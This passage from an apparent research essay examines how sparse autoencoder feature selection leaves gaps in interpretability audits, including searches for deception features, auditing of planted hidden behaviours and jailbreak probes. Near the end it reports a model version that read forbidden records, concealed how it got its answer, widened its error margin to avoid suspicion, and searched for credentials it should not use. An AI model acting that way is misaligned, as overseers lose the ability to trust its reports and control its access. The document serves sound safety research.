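Some filters exclude a particular kind of concept on purpose. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses an SAE to find concepts for an image classifier, then has a language model score them and drops those with low scores. The model is instructed to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help tell the classes apart and are not shortcuts, such as a description of the background. This is sensible for building a classifier that people can trust, but if the original network recognises boats partly by the water around them, the filter would remove a concept that helps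 explain what the network does.

Kulkarni and colleagues measured how many useful features a cut-off would lose in one image model. The claim that this loss is systematic and falls mainly on certain kinds of concept is still an inference from the fact that the usual tests suit features with a visible topic. Features that support copying or regulate confidence should therefore tend to score lower.

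Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 1,000 matter to the model's computation. Of these 1,000, 800 mark topics and 200 support operations such as copying. The interpretability scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher keeps every feature that scores at least 0.7.

| Kind of feature | Number | Average score | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
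| Topic | 800 | 0.8 | 673 | 127 |
| Operation | 200 | 0.6 | 32 | 168 |
| Noise | 9,000 | 0.6 | 1,428 | 7,572 |

The researcher keeps about 70% of the important features but loses 84% of the operations among them. The cut reduces operations from a fifth of the important features to less than a twentieth.

These numbers are invented. If the operation features also averaged 0.8, the researcher would lose the same share of both kinds, and the omission would not be systematic. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to collect features with a demonstrated effect under ablation, sort them by role and compare their scores. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

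### High scores from untrained models

A cut-off can also keep features that reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of different sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and tested the explanations, mainly with fuzzing.

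For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results from the trained and random versions largely overlapped. A random model has learned nothing about language, but it still gives the token "Tuesday" the same starting vector every time, which leaves a recognisable pattern in later layers. An SAE can learn a feature for that pattern, and the explanation "the word Tuesday" will accurately predict when the feature activates. In a control version, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

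Heap and colleagues found that features from trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference, so selecting the highest-scoring features may do little to favour the ones that reflect what the model learned. If abstract features are also harder to predict from a short description, selecting for high scores would tend to leave them out, but the experiment did not test this.

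The overlap is not universal. The random versions of the smaller Pythia models had relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues found that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also point to work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They argue only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs capture what trained models have learned, not that SAEs fail to capture it.

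Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check with a trained model and partly random SAEs. They made three kinds:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, each feature writes a random direction that never changes.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, each feature looks for a random template, and only its threshold and the direction it writes can change.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, each feature's written direction starts out random and has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

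On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version of one SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. The two kinds of SAE also scored similarly at picking out known concepts with a single feature, and at changing one fact about a city (such as its country) without changing others (such as its language).

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because a soft-frozen feature can still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of at least 0.8 lets its direction turn by up to 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to any given concept, and turning it 37° towards the concept gives a similarity of about 0.6. The feature's encoder can also change freely, and it determines when the feature is active, which is all the interpretability score depends on.

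The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for interpretability scores. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so training the encoder clearly matters. But a researcher with a cut-off of 0.7 would still accept those features, even though their templates were chosen at random. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

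### Keeping features that recur

If a high score is not enough to show that a feature is real, researchers can instead train several SAEs and keep only the features that appear in more than one, since a feature that arises by accident in one training run should be unlikely to appear in another.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) found that, on artificial data, features learned by several SAEs were more likely to match the true ones. They then trained SAEs side by side with an added loss term that encouraged them to learn similar features, which improved the reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2 small. Encouraging agreement therefore need not make reconstruction worse, but a better average reconstruction does not show that the SAEs still capture rare concepts.

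How much is lost by requiring SAEs to agree on their features depends on how many features recur when training doesn't encourage agreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted it as shared if both methods gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for an SAE on Pythia 160M with about 33,000 features, and 30% for one on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000.

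Training more SAEs recovers some of the features that a single SAE misses, but slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Keeping only features that appear in at least two SAEs would discard all of these.

Paulo and Belrose used the detection test on every feature in two of the SAEs to see how readable the unshared ones were. Features that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, so many of the unshared ones may well be noise, but a significant fraction of them scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its nearest match in the other SAE was an almost unrelated feature for characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

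The least active features were usually the ones that did not recur, so keeping only recurring features would probably affect rare concepts most. It would also discard a larger share of the features in larger SAEs, which had less overlap, even though researchers train large SAEs partly to find rare concepts. Longer training increased the overlap, as did using ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of TopK ones.

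Losing a feature does not always mean losing a concept. Two SAEs may divide the same content differently, as they can with a circle or a dense subspace, so that their features do not match even though both sets represent that content. Paulo and Belrose measured how many features a rule of this kind would discard and how readable those features are. It is still unknown how many of the discarded features represent something that the model uses and that the remaining features do not cover.

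### Studying features with attractive labels

Selection can also happen without any rule. Researchers browsing a library of features are likely to stop at the ones with clear, specific labels. The examples in papers are usually features like these, such as Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script.

The results from random models raise the worry that some of these features are only a by-product of the text. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this for the features that are easiest to label, those for one word and its variants. They identified these features in six language models by checking whether a feature's direction matched one token's vector much better than any other token's. They then ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that token. For comparison,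 they ablated other features from the same SAE with similar activity.

Ablating the single-token features lowered the logit for their token more than the comparison did in 178 of 208 tested layers, after correcting for the number of tests. This is good evidence that many of these features affect the model as their labels suggest. But most of the effects were small. For nouns, the largest group, the logit fell by an average of 0.06, and it changed by more than 0.1 for only 13% of the features. The effect was larger for numbers, with an average fall of 0.52.

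Calling some of the features "necessary" also seems too strong. Cho and colleagues decoded the activation at the same layer before and after the ablation, and compared the token's rank among all tokens. With one family of SAEs for Llama models, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features, so the rest of the activation seems to contain much of the same information. With SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. The ablation also did different amounts of damage with two families of SAE on the same Gemma model, so a feature's importance depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

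The study does not show that features with clear labels matter more than the rest, because it measured each feature's effect only on the token it is named after. A feature that helps the model copy words could have a large effect spread over many tokens and would look unimportant in this test. Single-token features are also rare. By a stricter definition based on activity, they amounted to about 1.5% of one layer's features in GPT-2 small and less than that in the larger models. To measure what they miss by following the labels, researchers would need to compare the total effect of well-labelled and badly labelled features on the model's output.

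### Adding labels to the training loss

Researchers could avoid some of this selection if training produced only interpretable features. But they can't simply add an interpretability score to the loss. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) points out that such ratings are not differentiable. Training works by calculating how a tiny change to each weight would change the loss, and a judge's rating of an explanation doesn't provide that information. Ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. This is one reason researchers use sparsity as a substitute.

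Human labels are easier to use. A researcher can list some concepts, mark which texts or images contain them, and reserve a feature for each. The loss then becomes

L = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty + μ × error in predicting the labels

where μ sets how much the labels matter.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) takes selection for interpretability furthest. It builds the whole SAE from a predefined set of concepts and applies it to prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Every feature has a known meaning, but a concept outside that set cannot have a feature of its own. That may be acceptable for controlling images, but it would not work for finding out what a model represents, because the features cover only concepts the researcher already thought of.

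Other designs combine features reserved for labelled concepts with free features that can learn unexpected ones. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature for each labelled concept and adds 10,000 or 100,000 free features. With that many free features, reserving a few for labels should take little capacity away from other concepts. *Concept-SAE* (2025), which works on images, trains its labelled and free parts in stages to stop the labelled concepts from leaking into the free part. The main risk with these designs is probably that people will examine only the labelled features.

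Labels can also help an SAE learn concepts that ordinary training leaves out, but only if somebody has labelled those concepts. Concept C, the faint one of the three imaginary concepts, had a net value of −0.01, so an ordinary SAE would leave it out. If the label term adds a reward of 0.08 each time a feature for C is correctly active, the net value becomes 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.08 − 0.1), or +0.006, and the feature is worth having.

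Kulkarni and colleagues add labelled concepts for this reason. Before they did so, their SAE had at least one feature for 96% of the 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 55% of a list of 7,827 concepts related to its training images and 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words. Some of these gaps are probably not real omissions, because many common words do not describe anything visible and each feature gets only one label. A feature for sofas might be labelled "couch", for example, leaving "sofa" without a feature. Still, it seems that an SAE trained without labels can miss many concepts that people already have words for. Adding those words to the loss would reduce such omissions, but would not help with concepts that have no name.

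### The case for selection

Researchers still have good reasons to select features. Reading all 65,536 features of Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE, at five minutes each, would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work. In the example with 10,000 features, 10% of all features mattered to the model, compared with 33% of those that passed the cut-off and less than 4% of those that failed it. Someone who had only a week would therefore learn far more from the high-scoring features.

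Many low-scoring features may also have no meaning to explain. Features that appear in only one SAE score lower on average, which is consistent with this, and nobody has shown that a large share of low-scoring features matter. Leaving out hard cases may do very little harm if the aim is to find some examples of what a model represents, or a feature that is useful for steering.

Selecting features for interpretability is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what else the model represents. With little extra work, they could rank the low-scoring features by their effect on the model and read the ones at the top. Wang and colleagues' measure of confidence could serve as a first pass, because it needs only one ordinary run of the model and one with the feature amplified, and no explanation of the feature. It should be good at finding features that regulate confidence, which the usual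 scores tend to miss. But it would miss a feature that swaps one likely word for another while leaving the model equally confident, so it would need to be combined with a measure of how much the predictions change.

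## What the omissions mean for understanding and checking a model

How much an omission matters depends on what researchers want the features for. The most demanding aim is enumerative safety, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues and call an ambitious dream. Researchers would list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of them, and use the list to guarantee that the model will not do anything dangerous, such as deceive people.

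A guarantee that a model is not deceptive has to cover everything in the model. If a list has ten million well-explained features and one gap, the deception could be in the gap. Researchers would also have to know how the features work together, since features that each look harmless could combine into a harmful plan. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no general theorem yet shows that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set of concepts in a model.

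### What it means to find nothing

Most language models probably represent deception as a topic, because people write about it. But an auditor wants to know whether the model represents that it is itself deceiving the user. Failing to find a feature for this is evidence that the model lacks the concept only if the search would probably have found the feature if it existed.

A search for a concept among an SAE's features can fail because the SAE has no feature for the concept, because the feature's explanation does not mention it, or because nobody examines the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a hypothetical safety team that analyses the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer.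 But a feature that the team never tested, because its description looked harmless, could still contribute to deception.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search should reassure the team. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the concept is present, and d the probability that the search would find it if it were. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the concept is present after finding nothing is

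p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here is a hypothetical example with p = 10%:

| Chance of finding the concept if present (d) | Chance that it is present after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 39% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The team would get a detection rate of 39% if the SAE had a feature for the concept 70% of the time, the explanation captured it 70% of the time, and the team examined it 80% of the time. Together, these rates reduce the probability only from 10% to about 6%. Getting it below 1% would require each step to succeed about 97% of the time.

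Searching a second SAE would reduce the probability to 3.9% if its failures were independent of the first one's. The failures would probably be correlated, because a concept too faint for one SAE to pick up is likely to be too faint for another trained in the same way. A guarantee also has to cover every dangerous concept. If there were 20, each with an independent 1% chance of being present, there would be an 18% chance that the model had at least one.

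The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. One way is to train models to have a hidden behaviour and count how often auditors identify it. *AuditBench* (2026) did this with an AI agent as the auditor. On one group of models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with its default tools, and an average of 46.9% when it also had one of five tools that use the model's internals. On another group, these tools made almost no difference. The best results came from tools that only prompt the model and read its answers.

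A success rate of 46.9% would reduce the probability in the example from 10% to 5.6%. This is only a rough guide, because the average covers several tools and behaviours that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise on their own. Still, 46.9% is far below the rate a guarantee would need.

Even a perfect search of the SAE would leave some doubt about which mechanisms the model contains. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE is a stand-in for the model, and that two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations. The model could therefore contain a mechanism that the SAE lacks.

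### Aims that tolerate gaps

Most uses of SAEs do not need a complete list of features. Someone looking for anything unexpected in a model needs to find only one real feature, and that discovery holds even if others are missing. Someone who wants to know why a model failed can use features to form a hypothesis and then test it in other ways.

A monitor for one known concept does not need features for other concepts, but it does need a reliable signal for that one. For example, a monitor that relies on a single feature to detect harmful requests will miss one in five of them if the feature does.

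Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and thinks more of it comes from controlling which concepts a model uses when no data isolates them. For example, a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies may rely partly on gender. Someone who can recognise the gender features can remove them without any examples labelled by gender.

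Gaps matter more for this use than they seem to, because if some of the gender features have misleading explanations, the person will leave them in and the classifier can go on using them. Marks also acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words worked well on this task, so the task was easier than it first appeared.

### Detecting known concepts

If SAEs separate out the concepts a model uses, their features should be a good starting point for detecting a particular concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline came from the front page, a sentence was grammatical or an athlete played basketball.

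The probes were simple classifiers trained to predict the label from a model's activation on the last token. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary probes took the activation itself as input and used logistic regression and four other standard methods. The SAE probes used logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose activity differed most between the two labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results on new test data. This design avoids making SAEs look good by training many SAE probes and reporting only the best. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options would have slightly lowered average performance.

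The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was poor. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes did not improve the average in either case. When they randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, they again found no meaningful advantage.

On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, a feature explained as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Its explanation was accurate for English text but did not indicate this limit.

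Another feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the explanations for Italy would have missed this feature and wrongly concluded that the SAE hadn't captured the concept.

One of the SAEs' successes was a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences suggested that about a quarter of the original labels were wrong. On sentences with wrong labels, the feature did better than logistic regression. But logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset had bad labels, so the SAE wasn't necessary for the discovery.

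The choice of baseline also mattered in another comparison. SAE probes that used every token in the text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from every token, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

These results are good evidence that someone with labelled examples should try an ordinary probe first. They are weaker evidence that SAEs omit concepts, because a concept might be present in the SAE but spread over more features than the probe uses. SAE probes did improve when they used more features or less sparse SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

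*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on SAE features from one layer. The probes on SAE features generally did slightly worse or about equally well, with some improvement where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. The SAE therefore seems to have kept most of the information about deception in these datasets, but this does not show that it had a feature anyone could label "deception".

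### Google DeepMind's reassessment

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on harmful intent in users' requests, a concept that matters for safety. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), then tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks not used in training.

An ordinary linear probe had an almost perfect AUC, above 0.999, on the new test set. The best single SAE feature did worse, although training the SAE further on chat conversations helped a lot. Probes using five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar data but transferred less well to the new jailbreaks, although the researchers had predicted they would transfer better.

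Some of the gap came from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, the probe's performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. The information an SAE loses may therefore seem dispensable when someone checks the SAE on familiar examples, but matter on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations for the rest. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the linear probe was combining many other concepts. Their results do not show which explanation is right, but under the second, the SAE's lack of a harmful-intent feature is not an omission.

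The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while, partly because of this experiment. Other researchers had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived tasks, and problems such as missing features and low sensitivity kept appearing. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, uses where they beat simpler methods should be easier to find.

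Marks disputed part of this reasoning, arguing that even if an SAE separated a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe that used only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. The experiment would then provide little evidence about whether the SAE was complete. This objection seems right, and Smith and colleagues partly accept it, saying they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better in this comparison. Their broader argument still holds because it rests on the shortage of successes across many tasks.

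The team still found SAEs useful for checking their own data. Through a feature for question marks, they discovered that only the harmless requests contained questions. They had to remove this difference because a probe could have used it instead of learning to recognise harm. The team remained interested in using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, and Google DeepMind later released the large Gemma Scope 2 collection.

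### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results are less damaging than they look because they come from detection and steering, where the researcher starts with a concept and uses the SAE to detect it or steer with it. They think SAEs are much better suited to tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

Movva and colleagues studied which news headlines get the most clicks. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model explain them. Each explanation became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, researchers used similar features to find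 out how a model adds 36 and 59. They found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50. Researchers would be unlikely to list these features in advance.

Gaps in the SAE do not invalidate findings like these. An unreliable feature also does limited harm, because researchers can test the resulting hypothesis without using the feature. If a feature seems to mean "surprise", they can have people or a language model mark which headlines express surprise, then check whether those headlines get more clicks. A feature that misses half of the surprising headlines can still lead researchers to the right hypothesis, but a monitor based on it would miss half of what it was supposed to catch.

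Peng and colleagues use "unknown concept" to mean one that the researcher could not have specified beforehand. It may be familiar once somebody points it out, as surprise is. Their method has to produce a description, because a hypothesis has to be stated in words. If the feature that best predicts clicks has no adequate short description, the explainer will write a poor one, the hypothesis will fail its check, and the researchers will drop it. The check removes false hypotheses but does not recover the true pattern behind the feature.

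Researchers can therefore still make discoveries when they skip the features they can't explain, but those discoveries lean towards things that people already have words for. This matters little to someone who wants a few good ideas about headlines, but more to an auditor, because an unfamiliar strategy for getting around a rule may be harder to name than a familiar one.

Researchers could measure how much predictive information their descriptions leave out. Suppose all the selected features together explain 30% of the variation in clicks, and the concepts with confirmed descriptions explain 18%. The gap is 12 percentage points. Some of it may come from slightly inaccurate descriptions, but a large gap would be a reason to look harder at the unexplained features.

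Researchers can also use features without describing them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoids choosing features by their descriptions because automated explanations have limits. Many of the features it selects are less active when a harmful request comes with a jailbreak, which suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. The paper reports that using individual features to explain the model's behaviour "remains quite challenging". A defence can work without such an explanation, but it is then harder to predict where it will fail.

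### How auditors use SAEs in 2026

AI developers now use SAEs in safety assessments, mostly to investigate particular behaviours rather than to list everything in a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes SAE features as one of several practical tools for investigating behaviour. Its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 cites interpretability analyses as evidence that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive (Anthropic's wording).

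The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, gives an example. An earlier version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran too broad a search and saw the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. Features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the margin of error.

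However, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model saw the answer by accident. This argument from absence is stronger than usual because the SAE had features related to cheating that responded later in the same transcript, so they could plausibly have responded earlier too. The argument would still fail if the model represents planning to cheat differently from having cheated, and the SAE has a recognisable feature only for having cheated.

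The same card shows that a reasonable label can miss part of what a feature does. Anthropic studied a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model was searching for login credentials it should not have used. Suppressing the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. Anthropic believes the feature represents both the forbidden action and the idea that the action is bad. Someone who had read only the label would probably have expected amplification to make the model behave worse.

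Anthropic also reported that when it tried to find out why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common late in training, it had difficulty tracing the changes to particular features. The features whose activity changed most were not clearly the ones with the largest effects on behaviour. Searching the training data for key phrases was sometimes more useful.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic used an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and chose important features by estimating their effects on the output. This is a better starting point than choosing features with suggestive labels, because it can find features that nobody can explain. But the card's descriptions of the cover-ups name the relevant features and leave out how many other influential features had no clear explanation and how much of the activation the SAE failed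 to reconstruct. Readers can't tell from them whether the named features account for most of what the model was doing or only a small part.

Some researchers state how they choose features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in a reward model, which scores responses during training. It selects the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, asks GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety, and keeps only those rated 5, the top score. This explicit rule lets readers see what it would miss, such as a feature that strongly affects the reward model's safety judgments but has a vague explanation.

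### What a careful report would disclose

Barez and colleagues recommend that every analysis state its coverage. For example, researchers who searched only the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate each component's influence on the output, should write that they found no deception circuit among those components, not that none exists. They also recommend testing the model's behaviour as well as examining its internals. For SAEs, stating the coverage would require at least three figures or rules.

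One is the share of the loss recovered, which measures how well the model works when it has to run on the SAE's reconstruction. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers feed the reconstruction into the remaining layers and look at the resulting predictions. The usual formula is

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

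where "loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues found that replacing one layer's activations in Pythia 70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and the loss is its natural logarithm, which rose from 3.22 to 3.69. If replacing the layer with zeros had given a loss of 10 (an invented figure), the SAE would have recovered 93% of the loss, even though the model's predictions had become much less certain. A report should give the losses as well as the percentage.

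Average loss over ordinary text can also barely change when an SAE omits a rare concept. If the concept occurs on one token in 100,000, and omitting it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. An auditor interested in deception should also measure the loss on texts that involve deception.

A report should also give the share of features that have an adequate explanation, along with the test and cut-off used to judge adequacy. It should give the share of the total effect on the behaviour under study that comes from explained features, because a few unexplained features can affect that behaviour more than many explained ones.

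A report should state the rule for discarding features, how many features were discarded, and what happens to the model when researchers ablate them together. Leaving them out was probably reasonable if ablating them changes almost nothing, but if it changes the behaviour under study, the explanation is missing something important, even if researchers can't identify what it is.

With these figures, an auditor could write, for example, "We examined the 2,000 features with the largest effects on these transcripts and explained 1,400 of them. None of those represents deceiving the user. The other 600 account for a quarter of the measured effect." This is much weaker than a guarantee, but readers can see where a deception feature could still be. To estimate the chance of having missed one, the auditor would also have to plant similar behaviours in other models and repeat the search, which takes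 more work than the rest.
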